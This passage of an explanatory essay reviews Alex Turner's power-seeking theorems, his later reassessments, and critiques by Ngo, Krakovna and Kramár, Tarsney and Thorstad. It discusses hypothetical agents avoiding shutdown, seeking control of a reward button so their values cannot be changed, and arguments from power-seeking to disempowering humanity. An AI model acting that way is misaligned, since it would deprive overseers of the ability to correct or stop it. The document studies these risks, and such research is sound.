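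More expressive methods also don't always favour power-seeking. Utility functions over action-observation histories are the most expressive objectives in Turner's ranking, and the full set of them is closed under every permutation of histories. This set shows no convergence, because the agent has as many ways to die as to live. His conclusion therefore requires methods that are expressive about outcomes and largely indifferent to the actions that lead to them. Rewarding an agent for dots, touchdowns or a solved cube is this kind of method. A designer who rewards each step of a prescribed procedure is using a different kind of objective, and the post gives no reason to expect the same tendency there.

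## From optimal choice to trained agents

In the counting argument, permuting the objective of an agent that favours one outcome produces an agent that favours another. This step doesn't require the agent to pick the best outcome available. Until the summer of 2021, Turner assumed that his theorems depended on optimal choice. Later that year he argued that they depend on a weaker property, which he called retargetability, a term he borrowed from the researcher Alex Flint. An agent is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its utility function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

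Turner and Tadepalli made this precise in 2022. In the simplest case, a decision process is retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. With n such permutations, the ratio of settings that favour B to settings that favour A is again at least n to 1, provided the permuted settings are all distinct and plausible.

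### Choosing without maximizing

Turner's main example was the satisficer, an agent that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold. The table compares it with other ways of choosing at Pac-Man's fork, counting the same six versions of the rewards 10, 5 and 0 as before. A version favours death or survival, whichever is more likely under it.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Favour the ghost | Tie | Favour survival |
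|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The lowest reward | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among rewards above 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among rewards above 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, two outcomes always qualify. If the ghost is one of them, Pac-Man dies half the time, which gives the four ties. Averaged over all six versions, he still survives two-thirds of the time under each of the first five rules. These rules depend only on the numbers, not on which outcome has which number, so they pick each outcome equally often over a full orbit, and two of the three outcomes are fruits.

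Making an agent less ambitious doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. Turner argued that an AI told to make at least 100 paperclips might not be safer than one told to make as many as possible, because most ways to reach either target may still require gaining power first. He proved that the theorems cover every rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options, including rules that seek the worst outcome.

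The process in the last row isn't retargetable. It ignores its parameter and always picks the ghost, so permuting the rewards has no effect. Turner gave imitation learning as a more useful example, because an agent trained to copy human demonstrations has no utility function to permute. He suggested that designers may want this kind of inflexibility, even though a system that can do many different tasks is worth more commercially.

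Retargetability alone doesn't tie the result to power. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a Pac-Man controlled by a number from 1 to 6, who dies at 1 and survives at the rest. Survival outnumbers death 5 to 1, although there are still only two fruits. If he died at five of the numbers and survived at one, most settings would lead to death. These counts reflect the range of available outcomes only if the parameter assigns values to those outcomes, as a utility function does.

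The agent must also be able to bring about the outcome it selects. A Pac-Man agent that presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost, but one that picks a final screen at random and steers towards it usually has to survive for a long time first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

### Redirecting a training process

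For trained agents, the process that someone might retarget is training, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Whether it can be retargeted depends on whether permuting the reward function changes what the policy does. Turner worked through a small case with three endings, candy, chocolate and a hug, where the reward function gives a reward of 1 for one ending and 0 for the others. If one action leads to each ending, a simple learning algorithm soon tries all three and settles on the rewarded one, so changing which ending is rewarded changes which one the agent chooses. But if there are a trillion actions and only two lead to chocolate, the algorithm will almost certainly never try either, and moving the reward to chocolate won't make the agent choose it.

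Turner and Tadepalli find the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a 2015 deep-learning algorithm that learned many Atari games from the screen image, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. Whatever the weights on the four kinds of item, DQN doesn't train an agent that leaves the room, so permuting the weights can't produce one either. The 3 to 1 result for item rewards therefore holds for an idealised player but not for DQN.

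They then imagine an algorithm that can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If all the items have different positive weights and the trained agent still stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword. This step matters only for an imperfect algorithm, since an ideal player would leave anyway to collect both items.

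The paper's example of a retargetable process is Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has reached. Turner and Tadepalli think it is "probably" good at exploring even when rewards for items are rare, and so more retargetable than DQN. This suggests that a better algorithm can strengthen the tendency without a change in the game or the rewards.

They label their next claims as speculation. They suspect that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to many different outcomes, so the tendency to seek power will grow as algorithms improve. In their view, training agents in 2022 was safe only because those agents couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to resist being switched off. They speculate that highly capable agents may come to pursue internal goals, and that different reward settings would instil different goals, much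 as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward settings would produce agents that seek power.

The second of these assumptions is weaker than the theorem requires. Permuting the rewards could change the agent's goal without permuting it in the same way. If swapping the rewards for keys and swords turned an agent that likes small rooms into one that likes blue rooms, the goal would have changed, but the counting argument would not apply. In 2021, Turner had suggested permuting the rewards in a simulated environment, training again and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If it doesn't for reasonable objectives, any power-seeking must come from something other than the retargetability of training.

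### What reward does to a network

In July 2022 Turner published *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, an essay that disputes an assumption in his earlier work that the reward function is the agent's goal. He argues that reward is better understood as part of the training procedure. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the reward for an action determines how the algorithm changes the network's weights, usually so that well-rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. The network need not represent the reward at all or have it as a goal.

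Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early in training, the computations that lead to reward concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its own future behaviour. Turner argues that the robot has no particular reason to press the button, because training has not made it value the button for its own sake, and pressing the button could make it stop putting rubbish in bins.

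Turner argues that training can select agents that earn a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who want many other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red one, an agent that likes red objects scores as well as one that likes reward. Turner also rejects the appeal to proofs that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. These proofs assume the agent tries everything often enough, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

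None of this implies that trained agents won't seek power. Turner's argument relies on instrumental convergence, since he expects agents with most goals to protect those goals from change. His collaborator Quintin Pope added that an AI might well want control of the reward button even if it didn't desire reward, so that nobody could use the button to change its values.

The objection weakens the January 2022 post where Turner treats an agent's reward as its goal. On the small grids, he assumes that the agent maximises the reward given by the feature weights, so that swapping two weights swaps what the agent wants. He is more careful in the StarCraft II and Minecraft examples, where he considers what behaviour training would produce under each set of weights. But his predictions there still assume that an agent rewarded for iron will generally act as if it wants iron.

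### Turner's reassessments

Turner had begun to doubt the value of the research before the essay appeared. In 2022, looking back on his PhD, he wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. He thought he had stayed with comfortable, well-defined problems because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they were important to alignment. His reason at that point did not involve the role of reward.

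In a footnote citing the essay in the published version of the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" loosely, as though it described a trained agent's goals. They note that rewarding an agent doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. When Turner announced the paper, he judged that this mistake was very strong in the 2021 theorem and weaker in the new paper, because the new paper also covers learned policies and doesn't assume optimal ones.

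On May 16, 2023, Turner added a note to the January 2022 post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post conflates utility with reward, that real-world policies aren't optimal, and that reward usually serves to update the network. He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed the later essay. The copy on his website now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception.

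Turner also changed his mind about an old argument with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so studying optimal policies could mislead people about real agents. Turner had compared his theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model that can be made more realistic later. Ngo answered that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon. He pointed out, too, that the goals a network is likely to learn may look nothing like the set of possible reward functions. For example, neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan towards outcomes.

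In a later comment, Turner conceded that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring him had greatly reduced the work's impact. But he added that the theorems are still interesting when applied to the utility functions that an agent might hold internally and use to plan.

By October 2024, Turner felt conflicted about this work. On his research page, he called the papers elegant and took pride in the 281 theorems of his thesis, but wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper. He worried that it led people to think optimal policies could help predict how agents trained by reinforcement learning will behave.

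So Turner withdrew the claim that the theorems are relevant to agents trained on a reward function, but he kept the mathematics and left open a possible use for it. The general condition in the January 2022 post doesn't require the parameter to be a reward function, as Turner noted at the time, so the plausible set could contain the goals a network might learn instead of the objectives a designer might write. But his case for closure would then lose its support, because it rests on how flexibly people can specify objectives, which doesn't establish how flexibly training instils goals.

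### Disagreement with the retreat

Some readers thought Turner had gone too far. A commenter on his PhD retrospective wrote that they often sent the 2021 paper to reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, who find a formal conference paper more persuasive than Omohundro's informal essay. The commenter also thought that others might build on the formal theory to design systems without power-seeking incentives. Turner doubted that anyone would ever credit his work on power-seeking with solving alignment. Persuading researchers of the risk is a real use for the papers, but a paper that does so by way of optimal policies could also pass on the misunderstanding that Turner regretted.

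Other critics argue that reward is sometimes the target. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant points to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing systems. These search through possible continuations and favour the moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, and winning is also what they are rewarded for.

Another participant argues that even an algorithm that does no planning itself can train a network that tracks reward. In the example, only one of two levers gives reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A recurrent network, which has a memory, is given its reward history and trained on many such switches. Once training stops and its weights are fixed, it still pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes over,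 because it has learned a procedure for finding the reward.

These examples limit Turner's thesis more than they refute it. In 2023 he restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods without planning, and he had always allowed that some agents might optimise reward. But the lever example falls within that restriction, and it shows that he can't infer what a network will pursue from the type of algorithm alone. In 2022 he had also seen no reason why an agent would think about reward early in training. In 2025 he conceded that a language model can learn to do so from its earlier training on text, and that training on human feedback may then reinforce such thoughts.

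The January 2022 post is still somewhat relevant to a system that plans to maximise reward, because permuting the feature weights also permutes what the system is trying to achieve. The system must still be able to find the outcomes that score highly under the permuted weights, which DQN cannot do in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learned goals, comparisons of power and catastrophe

In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

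In the example of Pac-Man's fork, suppose training shows that the apple is worth more than the cherry but never includes a ghost. Three of the six versions fit that evidence: (10,5,0), (5,10,0) and (0,10,5), with the ghost's value listed first. Pac-Man survives in two of them, so if he is equally likely to learn each of the three, he will probably avoid the ghost. If training had included the ghost and settled its value, the number of versions in which he survives would not matter.

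This answers part of Turner's objection, because the learned goal doesn't have to be the reward function. It doesn't answer Ngo's, because the result assumes that the agent learns a goal over outcomes and that training has no strong bias towards the compatible goals under which shutting down is best.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines a different premise, that one can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he concludes that the idea may be of limited use for prediction, because options can't always be ranked by power without substantial information about the agent's goals. The symmetrical coordinate grid in Turner's post is a small example, since the better side depends on the weights. Tarsney finds the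 idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that puts almost every outcome within reach is better than the alternatives for almost any goal.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad asks whether the theorems support the conclusion that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. He considers both of Turner's papers, the one by Krakovna and Kramár, and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. He targets the argument from instrumental convergence to AI agents disempowering humanity. In 2026 he maintained that the theorems don't establish the version of instrumental convergence that this argument needs.

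Turner's own examples show the gap. Pac-Man seeks power by staying alive, and the player in Montezuma's Revenge does so by leaving a room. Neither has to overpower anyone. To argue from these examples to a catastrophe, one must also show that the outcomes an AI could gain by disempowering people outnumber, in the theorem's sense, those it could reach while leaving people in control, and that the AI could succeed. Turner and Tadepalli accept part of this limit, writing that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They add that the results would be no cause for concern if, for example, the AI shared human interests.
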